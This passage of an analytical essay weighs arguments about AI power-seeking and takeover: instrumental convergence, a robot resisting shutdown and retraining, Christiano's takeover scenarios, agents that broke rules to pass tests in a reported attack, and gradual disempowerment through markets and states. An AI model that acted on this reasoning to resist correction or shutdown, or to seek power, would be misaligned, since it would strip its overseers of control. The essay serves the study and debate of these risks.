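The third premise applies instrumental convergence. Suppose the owner of a household robot is about to switch it off. The robot could stay on and fetch coffee, water the plants or tidy the kitchen, or it could be switched off and do nothing. Its final goal determines which of these four outcomes it ranks highest.

Now suppose only the robot knows its goal. If we have no reason to think it prefers any one of the four outcomes, each is equally likely to be its favourite. There is then a 1 in 4 chance that it does best by going off, and a 3 in 4 chance that it does best by staying on. If it could do 99 different things while on, the chance that it does best by staying on would be 99 in 100. A robot that wants coffee and one that wants healthy plants have different goals, but both have a reason to keep the owner away from the switch.

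Money helps in a similar way, because a robot that can buy things can bring about more outcomes. Resisting correction helps too. If the owner retrains the coffee robot to care about plants, it will bring less coffee, so preventing the retraining serves its present goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this last step, arguing that an agent that gives up a goal does not thereby fail to do anything its remaining goals require.

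Thorstad describes a general version of the robot calculation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. They model the world as a set of states, each with a reward, and treat shutdown as a state that leads only back to itself. They measure the power of a state by how much reward an agent could expect to collect from it later, averaged over the goals the agent might have. Suppose one action keeps open every kind of future that another does, and more. Across all the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the action with more futures is the best choice at least as often as the other.

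### Whether it would go as far as disempowering people

Thorstad accepts that power would help with most goals. But he denies that this makes an AI system likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, a claim the argument for catastrophe depends on. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

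Thorstad also objects to the counting. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. One could list harmful preferences he might have had instead, such as robbery, blackmail and murder, and they would far outnumber the helpful one. That wouldn't make him any more likely to be a criminal, because his preferences weren't picked at random, and developers don't pick an AI system's goals at random either.

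Another of his examples, adapted here to the robot, shows how fragile the count is. In this version, the switch sends the robot into a permanent dream, where it can count any of a thousand different sheep. Most of the possible outcomes now lie inside the dream, so by the same arithmetic the robot will almost certainly enter it. If that prediction is correct, developers have an easy way to make dangerous AI harmless. If it is wrong, because a clever robot would see that the sheep are much alike, then counting outcomes was also a poor way to predict what the robot would do about the switch in the original example.

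The best reply is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which answers a 2024 version of Thorstad's argument. Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events. The agent has more power when it can bring about a larger set of probability distributions over the final outcomes. He tries four precise definitions of "larger" and shows that, under three of them, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose more power than less.

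Tarsney concedes that this often predicts little, because many real options can't be ranked by power. An agent that finds nearly every outcome acceptable will want the power to rule out the few terrible ones, while an agent that finds nearly every outcome poor will want the power to raise the odds of the few good ones. Predicting which option an agent will take requires knowing which kind it is.

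The difficulty mostly disappears when an agent could gain enough power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position could be better by its own standards, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. A bank robber gains a moderate sum and still faces police, courts and other people with power of their own. An AI system with a good chance of controlling everything would have far more to gain, and might accept large sacrifices or risks for it. Tarsney also considers agents that intrinsically dislike seeking power. He replies that if people know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it.

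The reply shows that the prospect of near-total power could tempt agents with very different goals, but not that real AI systems will have goals of that kind. Tarsney acknowledges that he gives no argument that alignment is hard, and he allows that future systems may predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power. Thorstad would refuse to rob the bank however much was in the vault. The premise about power therefore depends heavily on the premise about training. Instrumental convergence does little harm if training can give an AI system scruples as firm as Thorstad's, but otherwise it could turn an ordinary fault into a dangerous one.

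Amodei has raised a related objection, that the power-seeking argument secretly assumes the AI is fixated on a single narrow goal. A commenter in *on the adolescence of technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, replies that people have argued carefully for this conclusion rather than assuming it. Amodei has since called for a slowdown, so he evidently thinks the danger is near without relying on the strongest version of the argument.

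### Whether people could stop it

Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and anyone trying to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything and think much faster. They might hack computers, persuade people, design weapons and take over robots.

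Switching them off would be harder than it sounds, because anyone who did so would be at a disadvantage against people, companies and countries that kept theirs running. Developers might also notice the problem too late. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Christiano's view that methods of risk assessment are probably not mature enough to show when things start to go wrong. He also worries that a company which held back a very powerful system for safety reasons might have it stolen, because security at the leading companies is too weak. Shutting down the original would not affect the stolen copy.

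Russell compares people facing superintelligence to chimpanzees, who probably couldn't list the ways humans might wipe them out. This fairly explains why nobody can describe in advance every method a superintelligence might use. But unlike chimpanzees, who had no such control over humans, people can build and test AI, decide what to connect it to, and set other AI systems to watch for trouble. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that the systems that create the danger are also among the best tools for defending against it.

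The words "sufficiently capable" also make the premise nearly true by definition, since an agent that people managed to stop would not count as sufficiently capable. The dispute is over whether developers would build an agent that capable before they noticed the danger and acted. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists what AI would first have to do much better, including planning over long periods, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Researchers can test for each of these abilities in advance.

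### What people inside the companies said in 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

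Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He said researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will go faster if they stop. Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* adds that he contrasted the two employers, saying many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic understood the risks and felt compelled to race anyway. He was hopeful that American companies could agree on a slower pace, but thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

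The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly heading towards one. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* points out that the percentage is a personal guess that Anthropic has not adopted. His statement that there is no plan is much better evidence, because he runs the work that would have to produce one. It supports the claim that nobody can yet align superintelligence reliably, though it doesn't show that nobody will learn how in time.

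In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) says the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense then, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 models could do these things, and researchers could learn from them how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. Amodei now thinks that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spend them on alignment.

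He gave two reasons for the urgency. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that agents with the same faults but greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that in six to 12 months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, so that outsiders could check what it does. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same, Business Standard reports,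 and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, also supported the essay. The plan does not call for a halt, and in his November follow-up Amodei still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

If Amodei is right, a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because some safety research needs models that can misbehave. But his view also implies that the time for such research may be short, since it lasts only from when models can deceive people until they can do it too well for anyone to notice.

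### What this side concedes

The people giving these warnings do not generally think that today's models could wipe out humanity. According to Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, Hubinger added that "the risk from present models is low" and that he was worried about the superintelligence that might come from AI improving itself. Russell told AFP that existential fears do not concern current systems. In an article carried by Gulf News, he said he thought human misuse, such as an AI-assisted terrorist attack, was the greater risk for the next year or two. Bengio and colleagues likewise concluded, in a report published before the summer's incidents, that current systems could not cause a loss of control.

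Both sides therefore place the worst danger in the future but disagree about how far off it is. Narayanan expects AI's large effects to take decades. Christiano sees a high risk of a takeover within three years and some risk within six to 18 months. His timeline is short even among people who work on AI risk, most of whom think the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months, according to Mother Jones.

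Christiano says the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents lacked the ambition to take over completely and did not treat people as obstacles to overcome. He sees the attack as a sign of how far the agents have already come. A sceptic can answer that the argument has to explain why agents would develop those two missing traits, since an agent that breaks rules to pass a test may have no interest in anything beyond the test.

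Russell wants governments to license AI as they license aviation and medicine. A licensing system that made companies prove their models safe before release could reduce the danger from misuse by terrorists now and from AI systems themselves later, so people can support licensing without first agreeing on when AI systems will become dangerous.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when these warnings appeared, which gave sceptics another reason to suspect, as Ng does, that companies use fear to impress investors. The Breakthrough Journal essay describes another theory, that the companies want an excuse to slow their enormous capital spending. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve an American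 monopoly. These theories give the companies different motives, and the first two are hard to reconcile, because a company that wants to raise as much money as possible has little reason to tell investors that it should spend more slowly.

Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He said that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in public and express more fear in private. Outsiders can't check those private conversations, but Coxon gave up his job. An employee who wanted to raise the company's value would also be unlikely to say publicly that it was behaving irresponsibly.

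Similar warnings come from people outside the companies. Geoffrey Irving, who once worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, was until recently chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) calls for a pause in AI development. He argues that the basic disputes about AI's future won't be settled until it is too late to change course, so governments will have to act without knowing who is right. His proposal goes further than Amodei's plan and is hard to explain as marketing for the industry.

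The companies' conduct is harder to interpret. OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August, and Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. But in 2026 Anthropic removed a promise to halt development if it could not control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate if it stopped. A company might do this because it sincerely feared those rivals or because it merely wanted to keep selling.

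The charge of marketing matters most where outsiders have to take a company's word. METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to measure how fast the company's research was speeding up, and Anthropic decided which figures the public could see. Anthropic had no such control over the evidence from the Hugging Face attack, which hit a different company and was a competitor's fault. The charge is therefore a better reason to doubt the claims about accelerating progress than to doubt that AI agents sometimes disregard their instructions.

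## How people already live inside machine systems

The dispute over dates concerns machines that nobody has built yet. Some writers think it distracts from the markets, government departments and companies that already determine what people earn, what they pay and what help they can claim. These systems have existed for centuries and now depend heavily on software. They can do great harm while following their own rules, so on this view people already know something about living under a machine that works against them.

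### Companies, markets and bureaucracies as artificial intelligences

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, develops the comparison in detail in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022). He starts from the premise that no one person can take in enough information to set the price of wheat or assess a million tax returns, so societies built systems that can. Each system discards most of the available information. A market reduces a drought or a change in taste to a price, and a benefits office reduces a family to ticks on a form, much as a neural network turns a photograph into numbers. The system then matches patterns in what remains. It can handle far more data than a person can, but it can't account for anything it doesn't record.

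People serve as parts of such systems. Danzig quotes the sociologist Max Weber, who wrote that individuals in the Prussian state obey orders without judging whether they are rational or moral. Danzig also thinks that people subject to these systems mind being misjudged more than not understanding how the system works. Callers don't care how an automated telephone menu works when it lists their problem and gets them through quickly, but when it doesn't list their problem, they have nobody to explain it to.

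The comparison fits today's AI less well than it fitted the AI of 2022. Danzig wrote that none of these systems challenged the human monopoly on conceptual thinking, but AI that proves major theorems plainly does. His practical conclusion doesn't depend on that claim. He expected the most pressing problems to come from how bureaucracies and markets use AI, because they already have the power and most of the data.

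Tim Maly's 2013 essay *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, published on Quiet Babylon, begins with a thought experiment about an AI that people reward by pressing a button whenever it gets an answer right. The AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to kill everyone and have the button pressed continuously. Maly responds that "we already have one of those", referring to corporations. He suggests that for a long time companies mostly had to make things people wanted in order to profit, so the goal of profit stayed close to human welfare without being the same thing, but that companies then grew strong enough to reshape the world to suit themselves.

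This is goal misspecification with a company in place of a neural network. Companies also fit the pattern of instrumental convergence, since a bank and a toy maker would both benefit from more money, more political influence and weaker regulators. But Maly, who admits he put the essay together hastily, moves between single firms and capitalism as a whole. Markets have no aim of their own, and Danzig cites a description of them as "mindless and purposeless". Arguments about what an agent would do to reach its goal therefore apply much less well to markets than to companies, whose directors can say what the company is trying to achieve.

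David Runciman, a political theorist at Cambridge, argues in *The Handover* (2023) that people began building robots a few hundred years ago and called them states and corporations. He says they are artificial, can do far more than any individual, and need never die. According to a New Yorker review quoted in Slashdot's *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, he compares the state to a general AI, which serves many functions, and the corporation to a narrow AI, which has a limited purpose. He credits these machines with making people richer, safer and healthier than earlier generations could have imagined, but thinks they may yet destroy us.

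A reviewer in the New Statesman (2023) found the book impressionistic and lacking in rigour. The comparison risks becoming too loose to be useful, because almost any organisation processes information and has some purpose. It is worth making only if it helps explain how real systems go wrong and what stops them. Two well-documented failures provide a test of whether it does.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

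On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by 5% or 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and for shares, reconstructed what happened. Investors were already nervous about European government debt. At 2.32 p.m. an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the fund sold them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned.

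The program was instructed to keep its sales at 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly it finished. This rule makes sense when heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, which was not the case that afternoon. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began trading them rapidly with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few people wanted to keep what it was selling.

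According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2.45. By then, investors other than short-term traders had sold about 80,000 contracts and bought only about 50,000. The fall in prices spread to ordinary shares. Many trading firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, which left even fewer buyers. Some shares in well-known companies sold for a cent and others for $100,000.

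At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard on the exchange's computer stopped the fall by halting trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no sale could go through (IFM, 2011). Buyers returned and prices began to recover. The fund's program kept selling into the rising market until 2.51, and by about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments before.

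The harm did not depend on anyone wanting a crash. The fund wanted protection, the fast traders wanted small profits, and the firms that withdrew wanted to avoid losses. In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to placing such orders. But the feedback between the selling program and the fast traders would have been dangerous even without him.

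### Robodebt

The Australian government took years to stop Robodebt, a scheme that used much simpler software to recover welfare payments from people it had supposedly overpaid. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission, examined the scheme in 2022 and 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. The government adopted the scheme in May 2015 as part of a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

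Robodebt's software compared the income people declared to the welfare department with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Officials had made such comparisons for years, but only to decide which files to investigate. They picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious a year, checked each one and asked the employer for details where necessary. Under Robodebt, if a person didn't explain a difference online, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had named, often a whole year, and treated the result as what the person had earned each fortnight.

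An invented example shows why this fails. A woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses her job. For the remaining 13 fortnights she correctly declares no income and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefit. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which the software spreads over 26 fortnights as A$500 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates that she should have received A$300 a fortnight and owes A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$2,600. A 10% penalty brings this to A$2,860, although she owes nothing. The law based benefits on actual fortnightly income so that people would get help when they had no work.

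The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those staff had worked out by hand. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact after receiving a letter. Once the full system started in September 2016, it sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as officials had previously reviewed in a year.

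People had to disprove the software's figures from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that recipients would have to reply online. Some people first heard of a debt from a debt collector. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting a young man's suicide. A former nurse in Melbourne told Canberra Daily's *Revealed* that the agency took A$11,500 from her bank account overnight, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She said she then could not afford medical care for her daughter.

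Several bodies could have stopped the scheme or forced the government to reconsider it. The table follows the Commission's account.

| Date | Who had a chance to stop it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers | They warned that averaging might not be lawful. Officials left averaging out of the proposal that went to Cabinet |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government | He accepted the departments' assurances and reported that the scheme's rules matched the law |
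| From 2017 | Members of an appeals tribunal | They cancelled individual debts, but the department ignored their reasoning in other cases. The tribunal did not publish these decisions |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm | Its draft advice said that averaging was not permissible. The department left it as a draft and did not act on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, after two people sued | He advised that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government gave up the practice in November |

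The government took about five years to act on its own lawyers' suspicions, by which time more than three years had passed since the full launch. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.75 billion in debts.

The phrase "without malice" fits the software better than it fits some of the people responsible. The Commission found that officials were oblivious to the effect on vulnerable people, or worse, callous about it. Australia's anti-corruption commission later found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department while it prepared the Cabinet submission and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission did not refer them for prosecution because too much of the evidence was inadmissible in a criminal court.

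These findings complicate the comparison with AI. A supporter of the comparison could reply that the officials were protecting a savings target and did not want to hurt anyone, much as an agent may deceive its overseers to finish its task. But this explanation also makes it easy to excuse people who knew better. Unlike the software, the officials were able to notice that it was wrong, and the Commission judged them as people who had made choices.

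### How much people depend on such systems now

Automation has gone furthest in finance. Danzig reported in 2022 that machines initiated about three-quarters of American share trading. People still decide what many of these programs should do, but they could not do this trading by hand, so without the programs the market would be much slower and smaller.

Software also decides which job applicants an employer sees. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School and colleagues surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany for *Hidden Workers* (2021). More than 90% of the employers used software to filter or rank applicants, and 88% said that it rejected well-qualified people who did not match the exact criteria. They kept using it anyway, presumably because reading every application would cost more. Applicants rejected by the software have no easy way to find out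 why.

Once hired, many people work under software as well. For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 managers about programs that instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. It found that 90% of the American firms used at least one such program, compared with 79% of the firms in four European countries and 40% of those in Japan. These figures include firms that use only simple tools, such as programs that record working hours, as well as firms where software sets the pace of the work.

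AI assistants have spread faster than any of these. In July 2025 about 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and several universities. That figure is now well over a year old. People also depend on assistants more loosely, because users can ignore bad advice, whereas the people who received Robodebt notices could not ignore the government. Software that has authority over people can do more damage than a far more intelligent program that only makes suggestions.

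### Which brakes AI removes

Companies can behave like badly designed machines and still be controllable. They need people to carry out their decisions, courts can punish them, and most of their decisions take days or months. A review of Runciman's book in The Irish Times (2023) points out that corporations depend on a legal framework that states create, and that their functions are much more limited than a state's. Their owners also have to live in the same world as everyone else. The table compares a company with an AI system that a company operates and an AI system that has escaped human control.

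| Brake | A company | An AI system that a company operates | An AI system outside anybody's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for people | Staff can refuse, resign or tell the press | Weaker, because fewer people see each decision | Much weaker, although people still maintain power stations and computers |
| Courts | Can fine it, break it up or order it to stop | Can order the company to switch it off | Have no owner to give orders to |
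| Speed | People usually have time to object | Often too fast for a person to intervene | Often too fast for a person to intervene |
| Owners' own interests | Owners are harmed if society collapses | Still applies to the company's owners | Absent |

In the cases that matter today, AI reduces the need for people and removes the limit on speed, but it leaves the courts in place. The last column describes loss of control, which nobody has yet experienced with an important AI system.

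To save money, the department designed Robodebt so that officials no longer had to look at each decision. An official who checked the file by hand might have noticed that the woman in the example was out of work for half the year. But many people elsewhere in the department knew about the fault and let the scheme continue, so having humans in an organisation does not guarantee that they will object. Jacob Coxon made a similar complaint about researchers at the AI companies.

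The courts were eventually able to stop Robodebt because the scheme had an operator who could be sued and would obey a ruling. A company that runs an AI agent can also be sued. But a court acts after the harm is done, and only when somebody has the knowledge and money to bring a case.

Delay matters more as systems get faster. In 2010 no regulator could have studied the market and intervened within a few seconds. The exchange's computer could pause trading that quickly because engineers had decided years earlier which price movements should trigger a pause. A fast machine can therefore limit the damage from other fast machines, provided that people know in advance what trouble will look like. Trouble is much easier to define for a market price than for an AI agent that writes code, sends messages and handles accounts, since most of the agent's harmful actions would resemble its ordinary work.

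Danzig suggests that people supervise AI as they supervise junior officials, with probation, regular audits and wider responsibilities only after a good record. He thinks testing a system once before release is not enough, because it may change and will meet situations that nobody tested. The suggestion is sensible for AI systems that make ordinary mistakes, but less reliable for a system with misaligned aims, which might behave well on probation for the wrong reasons. Societies also had centuries to work out how to supervise officials and traders, and Danzig warns that they will have much less time with AI.

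### Whether this history is reassuring

This history can be read hopefully. People once found markets and bureaucracies inhuman and alarming, and most now take them for granted. When these systems failed badly, governments usually responded. The United States created the SEC after the crash of 1929 and tightened financial rules again after 2008. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a consistent law on automated decisions and a body with the power to audit them. It also recommended that the government publish the rules its software follows so that independent experts could check them. Services Australia, which now runs the payments, says the government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle.

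But people can get used to a system without controlling it, and the early stages can be terrible. Danzig quotes the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who wrote that the market system was "born in agony" and that the agony lasted from the thirteenth century until well into the nineteenth. The people who suffered most were not the ones who later benefited.

People could also learn from these failures, as they can from air crashes, but they might not be able to learn from a loss of control over AI. *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, the New Yorker's review of Runciman, similarly objects that a murderous superintelligence would be "both genuinely bad and genuinely new", so the history of states and companies offers little comfort about it. That history is better evidence about the AI that banks, employers and welfare offices use now, which works within institutions that people have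 some experience of correcting.

Those institutions might also keep a dangerous AI from gaining real power. According to Kirkus Reviews, Runciman thinks AI is unlikely to master the world without the guidance of companies and governments, to which people have already given so much power. If he is right, the danger depends a good deal on how carefully they decide what to connect to AI and what to let it do. Every decision they hand over makes a later failure more serious, and people could slowly lose influence this way even if no AI system ever tried to take it.

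Danzig argues that a superintelligence that wanted people's help would have to know what rewards, threats and arguments would work on them, and that intelligence cannot replace this information. Companies and governments have spent decades collecting it. He therefore thinks that anyone worried about the power of future machines should worry just as much about who holds data on people and how freely it moves between markets, departments and AI systems.

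## Losing influence without a hostile machine

This slow loss of influence is usually called gradual disempowerment, after the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. They argue that people could permanently lose control of the economy, their culture and their governments even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system ever seeks power. They consider what would happen if companies and governments, which have always needed people to function, no longer needed them.

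### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that today's economies and states serve people fairly well. This is partly because people deliberately control them by voting and choosing what to buy. It is also because these systems depend on people, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen them run without us. A factory needs workers healthy enough to turn up, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea needs people to believe it and pass it on. This dependence gives even a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects a reason to keep them fed.

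AI that does people's work better and more cheaply would remove that reason. It would also weaken deliberate control, because people without wages have little to spend and workers nobody needs gain nothing by striking. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, such as addictive products, AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff, some of whom object on moral grounds.

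In the economy, people lose influence mainly because companies compete. A manager who keeps people in jobs that AI could do for a tenth of the price loses business to one who doesn't. Companies hand over single tasks to AI at first, then decisions about hiring and investment, because waiting for a person slows them down. As wages shrink, companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

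Culture has had a different safeguard. It needed productive people to carry it on, so beliefs that ruined their holders tended to die out. AI systems can produce and spread ideas without depending on people in this way, and people may come to spend much of their time with AI companions.

Politicians might still sign laws that AI systems drafted, explained and carried out. Rulers with automated police and armies would also no longer have to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd.

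Each system can at present correct failures in the others, as the table shows.

| System | What it needs from people now | What AI could supply instead | How it helps to correct the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers, and customers who spend their wages | AI labour, and trade between automated companies | Gives people money and the power to strike |
| Culture | Writers, teachers and audiences | AI-made material and AI companions | Shapes what voters demand and what customers refuse to buy |
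| State | Taxpayers, officials and soldiers | Taxes on AI companies, automated offices and weapons | Can tax companies, share out income and regulate media |

All of these corrections work partly because people are useful. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect these corrections to weaken together, until people can no longer command resources or influence what happens. In the worst case, people could not even get what they need to stay alive.

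### A government that stops depending on wages

This could happen in a hypothetical country whose government raises $100 billion a year, with $60 billion from taxes on wages and workers' purchases and $40 billion from taxes on company profits. AI then takes over most jobs. Revenue from the taxes that depend on wages falls to $10 billion, but profits rise so much that the taxes on them bring in $110 billion. The government's total revenue grows to $120 billion a year.

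A general strike used to threaten 60% of the government's income and now threatens about 8%. If the AI companies threatened to move abroad, they would put most of the rest at risk. Money spent on schools once came back as tax from better-paid workers, but a power station for data centres now brings in more tax than schools do. Ministers who wish nobody harm could spend a little less on people each year and be able to defend every budget.

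Citizens can vote against this, but a party that promises to restrain the AI companies also endangers the revenue that pays for voters' benefits. Voters also learn about the choice largely from material that AI systems have written, which makes the problem harder to see.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states funded by oil, which need less from their citizens and often give them little say. But Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, so a government's source of money doesn't determine how it treats people. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when the oil money arrived, which suggests that safeguards work best when a country sets them up early. On the other hand, even the least democratic oil state needs soldiers, police and officials, while a government with sufficiently capable AI might not. Oil states are good evidence that the incentive is real,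 but not of how strong it would become if a government needed almost nothing from its people.

### Forerunners and a rival argument

Christiano described a similar decline in March 2019, in *What failure looks like*. He applied the problem of goal misspecification to a whole society. A campaign can learn by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing her would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning is much better at tasks with easily measured results, so police forces might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and investors might grow richer on paper while losing any real say over how their money is used. People would fix the early problems by choosing better measures, but eventually the systems would become too complicated to correct without relying on more of the same optimisation. Christiano also described a more violent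 ending, in which AI systems that seek influence cause a sudden collapse.

Two years later the AI researcher Andrew Critch placed the cause in competition between systems rather than in individual systems. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he imagined companies that automate their management to keep up with rivals and then trade mostly with one another. They sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so regulators who look for harm to consumers find none. By the time people realise that the companies are pursuing something other than human interests, society depends on them too heavily to shut them down, and the companies gradually use up the land, water and air that people need.

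Critch told several versions of the story, including one in which managers were automated first and another in which engineers were, and all ended the same way. He compared the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, making a single AI system or company safe might change little while the competitive pressure remained.

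The story does not make clear why AIs that faithfully served their companies' shareholders would end up destroying the things those shareholders need to live. The best answer is that every board lets its software act too quickly to consult the board, because the other boards do, although all of them would prefer to slow down. In that case the boards have failed to agree to slow down, but a small number of large companies under one government might well manage to do so.

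The philosopher Leonard Dung reaches a similar conclusion about disempowerment with a different argument. It follows much the same steps as the case that the danger is years away, but it extends the timeline to 2100 and adds the premise that people will build AI capable of disempowering humanity if they can. The argument is logically valid, so anyone who accepts its five premises must accept that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance of that outcome at about 33% or more.

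Dung's argument depends on an AI system trying to take power, and he thinks extinction would be the most likely result. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that requires no such system and that people could survive for a long time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, therefore list "gradual aligned AI takeover" separately from takeover by misaligned AI. They say the dangers on their list rest on substantively different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject another. Someone persuaded by Thorstad that AI systems won't seek power could still worry about gradual disempowerment.

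### Whether people would notice and resist

The most natural objection is that people would see what was happening and vote to stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses sociology and history to develop this objection, saying that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as onlookers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and in 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and demanded protection from AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the machine-breakers were.

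These cases show that people notice, but they are mixed evidence that noticing is enough. The machine-breakers failed to stop the looms. The screenwriters won limits on how studios could use AI, and they had bargaining power because the studios still needed them to write. This suggests that resistance works best while employers still depend on the people resisting, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of power to disappear. According to Jedlička, they say little about the possibility of revolt and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it.

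Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be worldwide. The European Union has strong protections for workers, and China's Communist Party tightly controls the country's economy, so AI is likely to spread differently in each. Christiano anticipated part of this in 2019, when he wrote that some states might slow down AI but would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. That pressure might force a small country to give in, but a region as large as the EU could perhaps keep people in charge and set an example for others.

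Resistance may not produce a good outcome. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost out because of it, and he thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI exists. His criticism makes a smooth, unopposed decline seem much less likely, but it offers less reassurance about the outcome, because a society can fight over a technology and still end up depending on it.

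### Whether the owners would stay in charge

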